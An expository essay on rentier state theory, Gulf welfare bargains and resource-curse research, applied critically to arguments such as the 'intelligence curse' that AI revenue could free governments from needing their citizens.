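# The rentier ruling bargain and AI-funded welfare states

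## What do Gulf rulers give their citizens, and what do they get in return?

Some writers on AI fear that a government funded by AI revenue would no longer need its people's work or taxes, and could either pay them to stay out of politics or stop supporting them. They often compare this future to the oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf.

The Gulf monarchies are Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain. Their governments sell oil and gas abroad, tax their citizens lightly, provide free schooling and medical care, and employ a large share of working citizens. The ruling families make the final political decisions. Many political scientists describe this as a "ruling bargain," in which the ruler provides welfare and citizens accept having little political say. The idea grew out of an economic theory about where states get their money.

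### Rent and the rentier state

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning or controlling something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from productive work. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, most of the $60 difference is rent. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rent, usually from abroad.

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy proposed the idea in a 1970 study of Iran. Early work on it tried to explain why oil exporters stayed underdeveloped despite having plenty of capital, according to *Rentier State Theory and the Arab Uprisings* (Benli Altunışık, 2014). Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, and the political economist Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in a volume they edited in 1987. Luciani reprinted their chapters in a 1990 collection.

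In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) set four conditions for a rentier state. Rent must predominate in the economy, though he admitted that how much counts as predominating is a matter of judgement. The rent must come from outside the country. Only a few people must be involved in generating it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. The government must be its main recipient.

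The rent has to come from abroad because domestic rent depends on a productive economy somewhere in the country. Landlords can live off their tenants only if the tenants produce something, whereas money from abroad can support a whole society that has no productive economy. The condition that only a few people generate the rent rules out a country that lives on tourism, since much of its population works to earn the income, even though its beaches may be a gift of nature. The Arab oil states of the 1980s easily qualified by Beblawi's count, with oil bringing in over 90 percent of their budget revenue and no more than 2 or 3 percent of the labour force working to produce and distribute it.

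Luciani distinguished allocation states from production states. An allocation state receives income from abroad and hands it out. A production state has to tax what people at home produce, so it has a reason to care whether they prosper. Luciani wrote that an allocation state needs no economic policy and that "all it needs is an expenditure policy", in a passage Gray quotes in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*. He set the threshold for an allocation state at 40 percent of revenue from oil. In figures for 1972 to 1999 from the political scientist Michael Herb, which Benli Altunışık reproduces, Kuwait's share was 88 percent, the Emirates' 84, Saudi Arabia's 80 and Bahrain's 59.

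### From oil income to political quiet

In rentier theory, foreign buyers of oil pay the government directly, so it has little need to tax. Even after recent tax reforms, Daoud writes in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, Gulf taxes come to less than 5 percent of GDP, against about 25 percent in advanced economies. The government's main business at home becomes handing out the oil money through free services, cheap energy, land and public jobs. Beblawi described the resulting budget as a one-sided document, a promise to spend with virtually no taxation.

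Beblawi wrote that "with virtually no taxes, citizens are far less demanding in terms of political participation." He had in mind the history in which rulers needed revenue and taxpayers wanted a voice in return. Scholars of the Gulf reverse the slogan "no taxation without representation" and describe the oil states as having "no representation without taxation."

Reversing the slogan turns a demand that people make when a ruler taxes them into a prediction that people who pay no tax will not make it. The prediction could be false even if the demand is sound. People want a say over religion, law, war and police as well as over taxes. They may also want a say over how public money is divided, and a rentier state has an unusually large amount of it to divide. *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (Okruhlik, 1999) found this in Saudi Arabia, where the ruling family's choices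 about whom to favour with oil money created opponents among those who got less.

No one formally agreed to the ruling bargain. A Carnegie Endowment (2018) study calls such arrangements "implicit social contracts". Observers see generous welfare and few demands for power, and infer that citizens give up those demands in return for the welfare. But they would see much the same thing if citizens kept quiet out of fear, since rents fund police as well as hospitals. Citizens may not see the benefits as part of a deal at all. Okruhlik reports that by the 1990s Saudis regarded them as a right of citizenship, and people do not owe their rulers political silence in return for something they already have a right to.

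The closest thing to an actual trade involved a much smaller group, the merchants of Kuwait and Qatar. Drawing on the political scientist Jill Crystal, Benli Altunışık describes how these merchants, the most influential social group in both places, gave up their historical claim to take part in politics in return for a large share of the oil revenue. They had something definite to offer, and the ruler had a reason to want it. It is less clear whether the same description fits a million ordinary citizens.

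### Kuwait

Kuwait probably began the practice in the Gulf. In the early 1950s its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, decided to share part of the oil rent with the population, partly by having the government buy land from notable families at prices that were, in Beblawi's words, "hardly related to market value". Later governments continued the practice. After the Souk al-Manakh, an informal stock market, crashed in 1982, the state compensated "small" investors, which included anyone owed up to 2 million dinars, or $6.75 million.

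A Kuwaiti citizen today gets free health care, free education, subsidised housing, child-related benefits and a guaranteed public-sector job. Bryn Barnard, an artist and writer who taught in Kuwait for five years, puts the total at $33,000 to $60,000 a year in Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait* (2026). The interview is about whether Kuwait already has something like a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. But in *Kuwait*, an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA), Barnard gives almost the same range, $33,000 to $58,000, as the country's GDP per head. GDP per head measures what an economy produces, including company profits and migrants' wages, and nobody receives it as a payment. Readers can therefore conclude little from the estimate except that the benefits are large. Most of the benefits also arrive as services or as a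 salary for a government post, so they are much less like a basic income than the comparison suggests.

The bargain, if there is one, covers only citizens. Kuwait has roughly 1.5 million of them, and Barnard counts three migrants for each, which would make citizens about a quarter of residents. Migrants clean, cook, build, teach, engineer and manage. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's legal status depends on an employer, who may also hold the worker's passport. Beblawi observed in the 1980s that it was the foreigners who still earned their income by working, and that they were "part of the labor force but not of the society".

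Until recently, Kuwaiti citizens had more political say than rentier theory allows. Under the 1962 constitution they elected a fifty-member National Assembly, which could block laws, question ministers and remove a minister by a vote of no confidence. The assembly was a real check on the government, though Kuwait fell short of parliamentary government because the emir chose the prime minister and could dissolve the assembly. Al Khouri (2008), in *Kuwait*, pointed out that government revenue had nearly trebled in four years, from $23 billion to $67 billion, with oil supplying 93 percent of it. Yet 70 percent of voters turned out in May 2008, and the assembly was calling ministers to testify about possible corruption, when the theory implied that Kuwait should have been growing more autocratic. Al Khouri thought oil money might even help open politics, since a rich and stable government has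 less need of repression and can allow some dissent.

Later events have weakened that hope. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for a period he said would not exceed four years. The assembly was still dissolved in September 2026, when the country's highest appeal court sentenced several former members to prison. The charges arose largely from social media posts and included "challenging the rights and powers of the Emir", according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights in *Kuwait* (2026). Musallam al-Barrak, a prominent opposition politician, was abroad when he was sentenced to three years. The court also overturned the acquittals of 15 defendants, most of them former lawmakers, and convicted them without passing sentence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including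 Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026).

The government has also been narrowing the electorate. A decree-law of August 2026 takes away naturalised Kuwaitis' right to vote or stand for parliament, as Arab Times reported in *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The amendments also widen the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Barnard, who says the state has already stripped thousands of people of their nationality, sees the campaign as a way to reduce the number of people entitled to benefits. That may be part of the explanation, but money can hardly be all of it, because taking away someone's vote saves the treasury nothing.

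Kuwait does have one written contract, its constitution, which promises an elected parliament. In November 2026 the state news agency marked the constitution's anniversary by calling it the social contract between ruler and people, in a text Al-Anba carried as *The 64th Anniversary of the Adoption of the Constitution* (2026).

Kuwait's economy fits the idea of a rentier bargain about as well as any country's could, with its oil income, light taxes, public jobs and early purchase of the merchants' consent. Its politics are harder to explain. Kuwait had a combative parliament while the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with similar shares of oil revenue, had nothing comparable, so the share of oil revenue cannot explain the difference. It cannot easily explain the events of 2024 either, because Kuwait depended on oil just as heavily when parliament was lively. Earlier emirs suspended the assembly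 both in 1976, when oil income was high, and in 1986, after the price had collapsed. Kuwait has also imprisoned politicians for what they post online, which its ruler would have little reason to do if citizens had really traded away their political claims.

### Late rentierism

Such difficulties led the political scientist Matthew Gray to propose "late rentierism", the main revision of the theory, which he published in full as *A Theory of "Late Rentierism" in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011). Gray keeps the core claim that rents let Gulf rulers avoid democracy, but drops the claim that rents free them from society. He argues that even a very rich government depends on a minimum of legitimacy and tolerance, and cannot repress without limit.

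One of his reasons is that Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled between about 1980 and the time he wrote, while oil income per head never returned to its 1970s level, even during the boom of 2003 to 2008. Young citizens wanted well-paid, respectable jobs, and the state could not create enough of them by hiring more people into ministries. The ruling families had also learned from low oil prices between the mid-1980s and about 2000 that the money could run out.

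Gray lists five features of the states that came out of this. They remain undemocratic but respond to public needs and may tolerate some pluralism, such as a weak legislature. They open themselves to world trade while protecting favoured businesses. They have economic development policies, which Luciani's allocation state could do without. The state owns or controls the most important companies. The rulers plan for the long term, notably through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds that Gulf governments have built from oil revenue. Daoud observes that such a fund reproduces the old pattern, since its income comes from abroad, takes few workers to earn and goes to the government.

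Late rentierism describes the Gulf better than the original theory did, but it rules out less. For example, a state that "may allow some pluralism" could be Kuwait with or without its parliament. Gray did predict that election results in the Gulf were unlikely to change a country's leaders or its system for the foreseeable future, and so far he has been right.

### Buying people off or neglecting them

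The term "rentier theory" often covers two different predictions. The first is co-optation, in which a ruler with rents uses benefits to win over possible opponents instead of repressing them or sharing power. The second is neglect, in which a ruler with rents does not need the people's work or taxes and so lets their schools, hospitals and incomes decline. The "intelligence curse" that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe in their essays on AI is closer to neglect, while the Gulf states are known for co-optation.

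Both start from a ruler who can do without taxes, which explains why he need not listen to his citizens but not why he would pay them. Luciani's allocation state allocates more or less by definition, so the ruler's motive has to be explained separately, whether it is fear of revolt, the need for allies against rivals, or a sense of what he owes his people. Without such a motive, a ruler with the same oil income could give his citizens nothing.

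Saudi Arabia's ruling family favoured people from Najd, its home region, with contracts and government posts. In the Eastern Province, where the oil is, the Shia minority worked in the oil industry but had few schools or hospitals. Riots broke out there in 1979 and 1980, and Okruhlik notes that the oil money for developing the province came afterwards. The state began to spend on people there only when they became a threat, although they had been useful to it for years.

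## When do rulers with oil money share it, and does sharing keep citizens quiet?

Saudi Arabia's rulers developed the Eastern Province only after people there had rioted, which suggests that rulers share oil money when they have something to fear. One province is weak evidence for a general rule, but political scientists have spent the past twenty-five years comparing oil states with other countries. Most of them first asked more broadly whether oil helps authoritarian governments survive. The claim that it does is part of the "resource curse", the disputed idea that natural resource wealth tends to harm a country's growth, institutions or democracy.

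### Does oil keep authoritarian governments in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data from 113 countries to test whether oil makes governments less democratic, as Middle East specialists had claimed for two decades. He scored each country's government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, for 1971 to 1997. He compared the score with the country's fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP, controlling for income, religion, the country's earlier score and other factors. He estimated that oil lowered the score by 1.5 points in a country that relied on it as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995.

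Ross proposed three explanations. The "rentier effect" covers the low taxes and generous spending that Beblawi described, and the use of oil money to stop independent groups from forming. In the "repression effect", governments spend oil money on soldiers and police. In the "modernization effect", a country can grow rich on oil without gaining much of the education and skilled jobs that growth usually brings. Education and skilled jobs make people better able to organise and to bargain with those in power.

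Ross tested whether low taxes explained why oil states were undemocratic. Accounting for taxes reduced oil's estimated effect by 17 percent. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7 percent and for military spending by 6 percent, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The spending measure was also too crude to show much about welfare, since it combined schools and hospitals with everything else governments bought.

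A deeper problem was that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Researchers often address this with "fixed effects", a method that essentially compares each country with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he used this method, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income rose, as the resource curse predicts. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, only eight did. Nineteen showed the opposite pattern, and the rest showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

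Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data. No country had produced much oil before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949, so the data for most of the two centuries can't show oil's effects. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the rent from the oil they pumped in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' holdings or forced them to accept better terms. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If rent protects a ruler because he can spend it, oil should have begun to protect rulers only around then.

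Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7 percent for countries without oil and 1.56 percent for countries with it. It was only 0.74 percent for larger producers with oil income above $500 a person. Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil states mainly with their own past, because that misses how much other countries changed. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster.

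Andersen and Ross's reply is more convincing about the democracy gap between countries with and without oil than about its cause. They admit they cannot prove nationalisation opened the gap, and the countries that became democratic in the 1980s and 1990s may have done so for reasons unrelated to their lack of oil. Oil's effect was also modest. It explained about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984, although Andersen and Ross think their model understates the effect.

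Another objection, which Smith and Waldner make in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), is that scholars mistook events particular to the Middle East for a worldwide pattern. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, as has Indonesia, while those in Africa have a mixed record. Smith and Waldner find the curse almost entirely among the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they think survivorship bias exaggerates it even there. If oil helped tiny monarchies stay independent while larger neighbours absorbed similar ones without oil, the data would include only the oil-rich survivors. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this bias, they found no evidence of a curse.

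Ross's original results give them some support, because allowing for the Arabian Peninsula cut the effect of oil by about 60 percent. But oil and autocracy also go together elsewhere. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, noted that no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico, including Russia, Angola and Gabon, had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also cited a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a negative effect of oil on democracy overall. Pooling studies cannot correct a flaw they share, though, and all research on this subject must rely on the same few dozen oil producers.

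Some researchers study discoveries of giant oil fields because a ruler has less control over when oil is found than over how much is pumped. *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024) estimates that such discoveries lower an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 percent. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders between 1950 and 2010, which found that oil discoveries protected leaders only where democracy was weak. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is still no consensus on whether a political resource curse exists.

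Oil probably helps autocrats already in power stay there, at least since governments took over the oil rent. But these studies cannot show whether they stay by paying for hospitals or police.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of a little over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money for itself.

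*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) tries to explain why some rulers with oil money share it and others don't. Rentier theory, as Beblawi and Luciani framed it, predicts that rulers will use the money to co-opt citizens, as in Oman. Formal models of dictatorship predict that rulers will neglect them, as in Equatorial Guinea, partly because a ruler may fear what educated people will demand. Eibl and Hertog take neglect as their starting point and argue that a ruler turns to welfare when he faces an organised movement with mass support that wants to take over the central government. Welfare can then draw away the movement's supporters, and oil lets him pay for it without underfunding his army or taxing his allies.

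The argument is based on the case of Oman and draws on British diplomatic records. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered there in the mid-1960s, would spend little of the new money on his people. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

A left-wing rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. The rebels' main complaint was that Omanis remained poor while oil income grew and neighbouring Gulf countries became richer. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country, and the next year a second group began organising discontented young people across the mainland. When that group attacked the army there in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing.

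Qaboos began providing schools, clinics and water within days of taking power. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. In the records, Qaboos repeatedly asks for development projects and describes them as necessary for stability. Eibl and Hertog point out that the British diplomats, who might have flattered Qaboos, had complained freely about his father.

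A ruler who feels threatened does not always share oil money. Said faced the rebellion for five years and never changed his mind. The threat brought welfare to Oman by leading to his overthrow, which might not have happened without an impatient heir and a foreign power willing to help the heir.

To test whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog used a worldwide dataset that rates how serious a threat such movements pose in each country and year. Nobody can observe the same country both with and without a threat, so they applied a method called generalised synthetic control. It first finds trends shared by countries that faced no such threat. It then uses the years before the threat to estimate how closely each threatened country followed those trends, and projects how that country would have developed without the threat. The estimated effect is the difference between what actually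 happened and this projection.

In oil-rich countries that had faced a movement seeking central power, secondary school enrolment over the next fifteen years was 15 percentage points higher than projected. Access to health care and good basic education also became more equal. In oil-poor countries, similar movements made almost no difference to secondary enrolment. Eibl and Hertog attribute this to tighter budgets, which force poorer rulers to choose between paying soldiers and paying teachers.

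Separatist movements did not have the same effect. Separatists want to govern themselves, and better schools across the country do not give them self-rule. They also threaten only part of the territory, so a ruler has little reason to pay for welfare elsewhere. He is more likely to send the army or to punish the region by withdrawing services. The evidence is less clear than this reasoning, because access to education did become more equal in oil states facing separatists, and the estimate for secondary enrolment rests on just four countries.

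Even the 15-point result comes from only nine threatened countries, and the threats were not random. Bad schools may help produce rebels, and a country with bad schools may have been about to improve them anyway. Eibl and Hertog reduced this risk by matching countries on their earlier trends, and they found no effect when they reran the test as if each threat had come two years earlier. The result held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, which may have made fewer demands for redistribution. It also disappeared when they replaced oil rents with mineral rents and foreign aid, although those sums were much smaller.

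Eibl and Hertog's study is good evidence that a threat can make an oil ruler more generous. But they did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil, so the study gives no direct evidence that a secure oil ruler will neglect his people.

It also measures what rulers provided, not whether citizens became quiet as a result. In Oman, a British dispatch of 1970 reported that civilian government was bringing Dhofaris back to the sultan's side and splitting the rebels. But Qaboos was also building up his army, which still took 45 percent of a much larger budget in 1975, and Iran gave him military help. The rebels lost in 1976, and nobody can say how much the clinics contributed. Across the wider set of countries, repression rose after threats of every kind.

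### When is welfare worth the price?

A richer ruler might pay for welfare at a lower risk of overthrow than a poorer one would. Suppose a ruler receives rents of 100, and welfare costing 20 would remove any threat of overthrow. If he pays, he keeps 80 for certain. If he refuses, he keeps 100 unless he is overthrown, in which case he keeps nothing. With a 10 percent chance of overthrow, refusing leaves him 90 on average, so he refuses. With a 30 percent chance, it leaves him 70, so he pays. The two choices are worth the same at 20 percent. If his rents were 200 and welfare still cost 20, that threshold would fall to 10 percent.

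A poorer ruler with rents of 40 would have to give up half his income for the same welfare, so he pays only if the chance of overthrow is above 50 percent. Any ruler in this example pays when the chance of overthrow exceeds the cost of welfare divided by his rents. Population size also matters, because the same services cost far more for fifty million people than for one million.

If welfare only halves the chance of overthrow, the richer ruler does not pay for it until that chance passes 33 percent. If cheaper police, costing 10, would remove the threat just as well, he never pays for welfare. Real rulers cannot know these numbers, which may be one reason they tend to spend on both welfare and police.

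### What happens when the benefits shrink?

If the richer ruler's rents fell from 100 to 50, he would provide welfare only if his chance of being overthrown were at least 40 percent. A ruler facing a 30 percent chance would provide welfare during a boom and stop in a slump, provided that stopping did not make people angrier. Stopping probably would make them angrier, because everyone who loses a benefit has the same grievance at the same time. Eibl and Hertog give this as one reason why welfare tends to outlast the threat that produced it. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the end of the 1970s, but its government kept providing generous services.

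Gulf rulers faced this problem after the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. The Emirates stopped fixing petrol prices in 2015, and Saudi Arabia raised the prices of fuel, water and electricity at the end of that year. Both introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in January 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate in 2020. Bahrain and Oman brought in the tax as well. In 2025 Oman's sultan decreed the first personal income tax in the Gulf, which will apply only to high earners from 2028.

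Neither Saudi Arabia nor the Emirates gave citizens a share of political power in return, and neither saw mass protests. This counts against the simple prediction that Gulf citizens would demand representation once they had to pay tax. Some scholars had already doubted that prediction. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but never pressure for democracy. In Ross's data, the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years.

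But the rulers made the cuts carefully. Saudi Arabia reduced public employees' allowances in September 2016 and restored them the following April. It began paying cash to lower- and middle-income households shortly before the 2018 tax took effect, and within days of its start the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals a month for public employees. In Oman, people protested over unemployment in May 2021, a month after the new tax began, and the sultan promised thousands of jobs. These rulers evidently still thought public anger could hurt them. It is harder to judge whether their citizens were content, since fear could also have kept them from protesting.

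The Gulf has also not yet had to manage without oil money. Andersen and Ross note that most oil-rich governments keep savings funds and borrow when prices fall, so they can shield their citizens from some of the effects of a few bad years. A long decline in production is a harder test. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, reports on 36 countries whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries. This is consistent with oil money having held back demands for power, although a ruler whose oil is running out has less to spend on police as well as on welfare.

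Cutting benefits gradually may not be a ruler's safest course. The economists Tito Cordella and Harun Onder found that large transfers of oil money to citizens can prevent conflict, while small ones can trigger it. One possible reason is that a small payment leaves people with most of their grievances and a little more money to act on them. In the invented example, a ruler who spent 5 on welfare when peace cost 20 might lose the 5 and still face the revolt.

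## Why might AI revenue free governments from depending on their people?

The ruler in that example spends on welfare only because his people might overthrow him. Because he has oil money, he doesn't need their taxes, though he still needs some of them as soldiers and officials. Between December 2024 and April 2025, two writers on AI, Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, argued that AI could almost completely end a government's need for its people.

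### How the argument developed

Laine started from wages rather than oil. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), he assumed that AI would do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He then asked why states treat their people well.

Laine gave three reasons why states came to help their people: moral ideas changed with the Enlightenment, growth made it affordable to help the poor, and industrial states gained from having educated, prosperous and fairly free citizens. AI would make help even more affordable, and Laine wasn't sure how it would affect moral ideas. But a state that got its work from AI would no longer gain much from its citizens' education or prosperity. He wrote that people after labour-replacing AI would be "less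 a resource to be mined and more just irrelevant," whereas feudal lords had at least wanted something from their peasants.

People have leverage over their government today because workers in important industries can strike and soldiers can mutiny. People can also argue that investing in them will make the country stronger in ten years. Laine thought none of this would work once AI ran the economy and the army.

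Laine did not think people would necessarily become poor. Governments could pay a basic income out of AI wealth, and if growth were explosive enough, even private charity might be enough. By his calculation, American billionaires' wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before 1 percent of it could give everyone on Earth $500,000. In his best case, the world would resemble a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, with AI in place of oil. He worried mainly that people would be comfortable but unable to rise in society or change anything.

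The next month, Drago named the idea in *The Intelligence Curse* and predicted a much darker outcome. To build an "evidentiary case" for it, he turned to the resource curse. He expected that, by default, the world would resemble "the worst rentier states," with a few extraordinarily rich owners and poverty for everyone else. He thought this outcome could become permanent within one to five years of AI overtaking people at most work.

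Drago and Laine reworked both essays into a joint series, *The Intelligence Curse*, in April 2025. In January, Drago had written that rentier states "in most cases" leave all but a few people in abject poverty. The series changed this to "in many cases," which is easier to defend, but still predicted that governments living on AI revenue would neglect their people.

### The argument step by step

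The series amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. States and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their power by voting or revolting.
2. AI will do most people's work better and more cheaply, so employers will stop hiring people.
3. States and companies will then get their revenue from AI and from the businesses that own or use it.
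4. People whom neither the economy nor the army needs will find it hard to threaten anyone.
5. States and companies will therefore lose their reasons to invest in people, and by default they will stop.

The first premise explains much of ordinary government. A state can tax only what people produce, so it can raise more money by making them more productive, and it builds schools, roads and courts partly for that reason. Software companies likewise offer high salaries and free meals because their engineers could leave. But Drago and Laine go further, writing that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." This leaves out moral ideas, which Laine had listed in December as a separate reason.

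In a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine grant that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives, but they expect competition between states to overcome this resistance in the long run. They give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. By the same logic, a state that spent heavily on people who added nothing to its strength would fall behind one that spent the money on AI.

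To support the middle premises, Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. Both take immense capital to exploit, a few companies and states control both, and those who live on the income don't need ordinary people for revenue. The last similarity is what they are trying to show, so it can't also be evidence. They need the premise that AI will replace workers rather than help them. Drago illustrated this premise with a company that buys laptops for its analysts. The company still needs analysts to use the laptops, but it wouldn't need them if an AI agent did an analyst's whole job for $10,000 a year.

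If Drago and Laine are right, governments will tax corporations instead of workers. Schools will suffer even if parents still want human teachers, because the state will have no economic reason to pay for them. Welfare for the unemployed will bring the state no economic return either, since there will be no jobs for them to go back to. A government could tax AI companies to pay a basic income, but they think it might then fall behind governments that didn't.

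They propose watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They write that when other countries' revenue starts to look like that, "you'll know the intelligence curse is taking hold."

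A high corporate share would be a reasonable sign that a government needs its people's taxes less, but it is a poor sign that the government neglects its people, because Norway is on the list and is also the main example given of a country that escaped the resource curse. Norway's 30 percent is also below Luciani's 40 percent threshold for an allocation state. A government could also raise the corporate share just by cutting income tax.

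### Why they expect neglect

Drago and Laine acknowledge that some oil rulers share their money. They cite Eibl and Hertog's work on Oman and describe welfare that rulers provide under threat of revolt as a third way out of the resource curse, but a "less relevant" one than good institutions or a diversified economy. Drago had dismissed Oman as a model in a January footnote. The series gives three objections to relying on this third way.

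A ruler who buys people off with welfare still has the same incentives, so the country has not really broken the resource curse, but that matters little to a family that now has a clinic. The ruler can always go back to repression, though Oman's welfare outlasted the left-wing movements that prompted it by decades. Rich countries with welfare states would start from Oman's position, since their governments would have to take benefits away from people who already had them, unlike the government of Equatorial Guinea, which never provided much.

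The remaining objection is the most important. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions everywhere. A government could then spot nearly every serious threat, and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. If so, taking benefits away would no longer be dangerous for the government, and Oman's experience would offer little reassurance.

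There is some evidence that surveillance can reduce unrest. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research on Chinese local governments, which bought facial-recognition systems after protests and then had less unrest. But reducing local protests is a much smaller achievement than foreseeing nearly every threat to the state.

Even a large fall in the risk of revolt need not end welfare. Suppose a ruler has rents of 100 and can remove a 30 percent chance of overthrow by spending 20 on welfare. If surveillance cuts that chance to 5 percent, paying leaves him 80 and refusing leaves him 95 on average, so he stops paying. But if AI has also raised his rents to 1,000, paying leaves him 980 and refusing leaves him 950 on average, so he keeps paying. The same welfare now costs him only 2 percent of his rents, so he will pay as long as the chance of overthrow is above 2 percent.

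The richer ruler pays for welfare in this example only because buying peace still costs 20. If people demanded more as the country grew richer, raising the cost to 100, he would keep 900 by paying and 950 by refusing. This could happen, since the rebels in Dhofar compared themselves with richer neighbours. But AI might also lower the cost of welfare by making medicine and teaching cheaper. If welfare cost only 4, even the ruler with rents of 100 would pay when the risk of revolt was 5 percent. If the risk were zero, fear would not make him pay however rich he was, so it matters a great deal whether surveillance makes revolt unlikely or impossible.

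Drago and Laine argue against counting on abundance to make welfare too cheap to refuse. They write that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point, and that people should not trust an arrangement in which they have no power. The second point seems stronger to me, because the first might not apply to a ruler who can buy safety for 2 percent of his income.

### Do most Saudis and Omanis live in poverty?

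Some later writing leaves out the example of generous oil states. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax," a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes.) They warn that governments living on taxes from AI could lose interest in their citizens, and they cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as precedents, writing that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty."

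This claim is wrong about Oman. By 2010 its child mortality was less than a third of the Middle East average, which would be very unlikely if most Omanis lived in abject poverty. The claim also fits badly with Saudi Arabia's public jobs and cash payments to households. Saudi welfare has been uneven, to the disadvantage of the Shia of the Eastern Province, but that doesn't amount to general destitution. Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s, is a better example of an oil state with widespread poverty.

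Irwin and colleagues' three countries are all on Drago and Laine's list of rentier states, as is Norway. But Drago and Laine use the phrase "abject poverty" for Congo, and quote it about Equatorial Guinea, not Oman. The mistake turns two of the best-known cases of co-optation into cases of neglect. A reader who believed it would think that oil rulers never share their wealth, and would have no reason to ask why some do.

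### Taxes, soldiers and judges

In the same month as Drago's essay, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that governments serve people partly because voters make them, but perhaps more because governments need people's cooperation to function. They examine three kinds of cooperation that AI might replace.

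As in rentier theory, a government funded by AI profits instead of its people's taxes would have less reason to develop their skills or give them representation. This tax argument has the most historical precedent, but Ross found that low taxes accounted for only about a sixth of oil's effect on democracy.

Governments also depend on people to staff the police and the army. A government can't treat soldiers' families too badly without risking a coup, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would weaken both limits. AI could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grew. No oil state has had automated forces, so we can learn little about their effects from the Gulf.

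Finally, people write, interpret and enforce the law. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if AI did much of this work, laws could become too complex for citizens to understand or use against the state. Judges and officials would also have less room for discretion.

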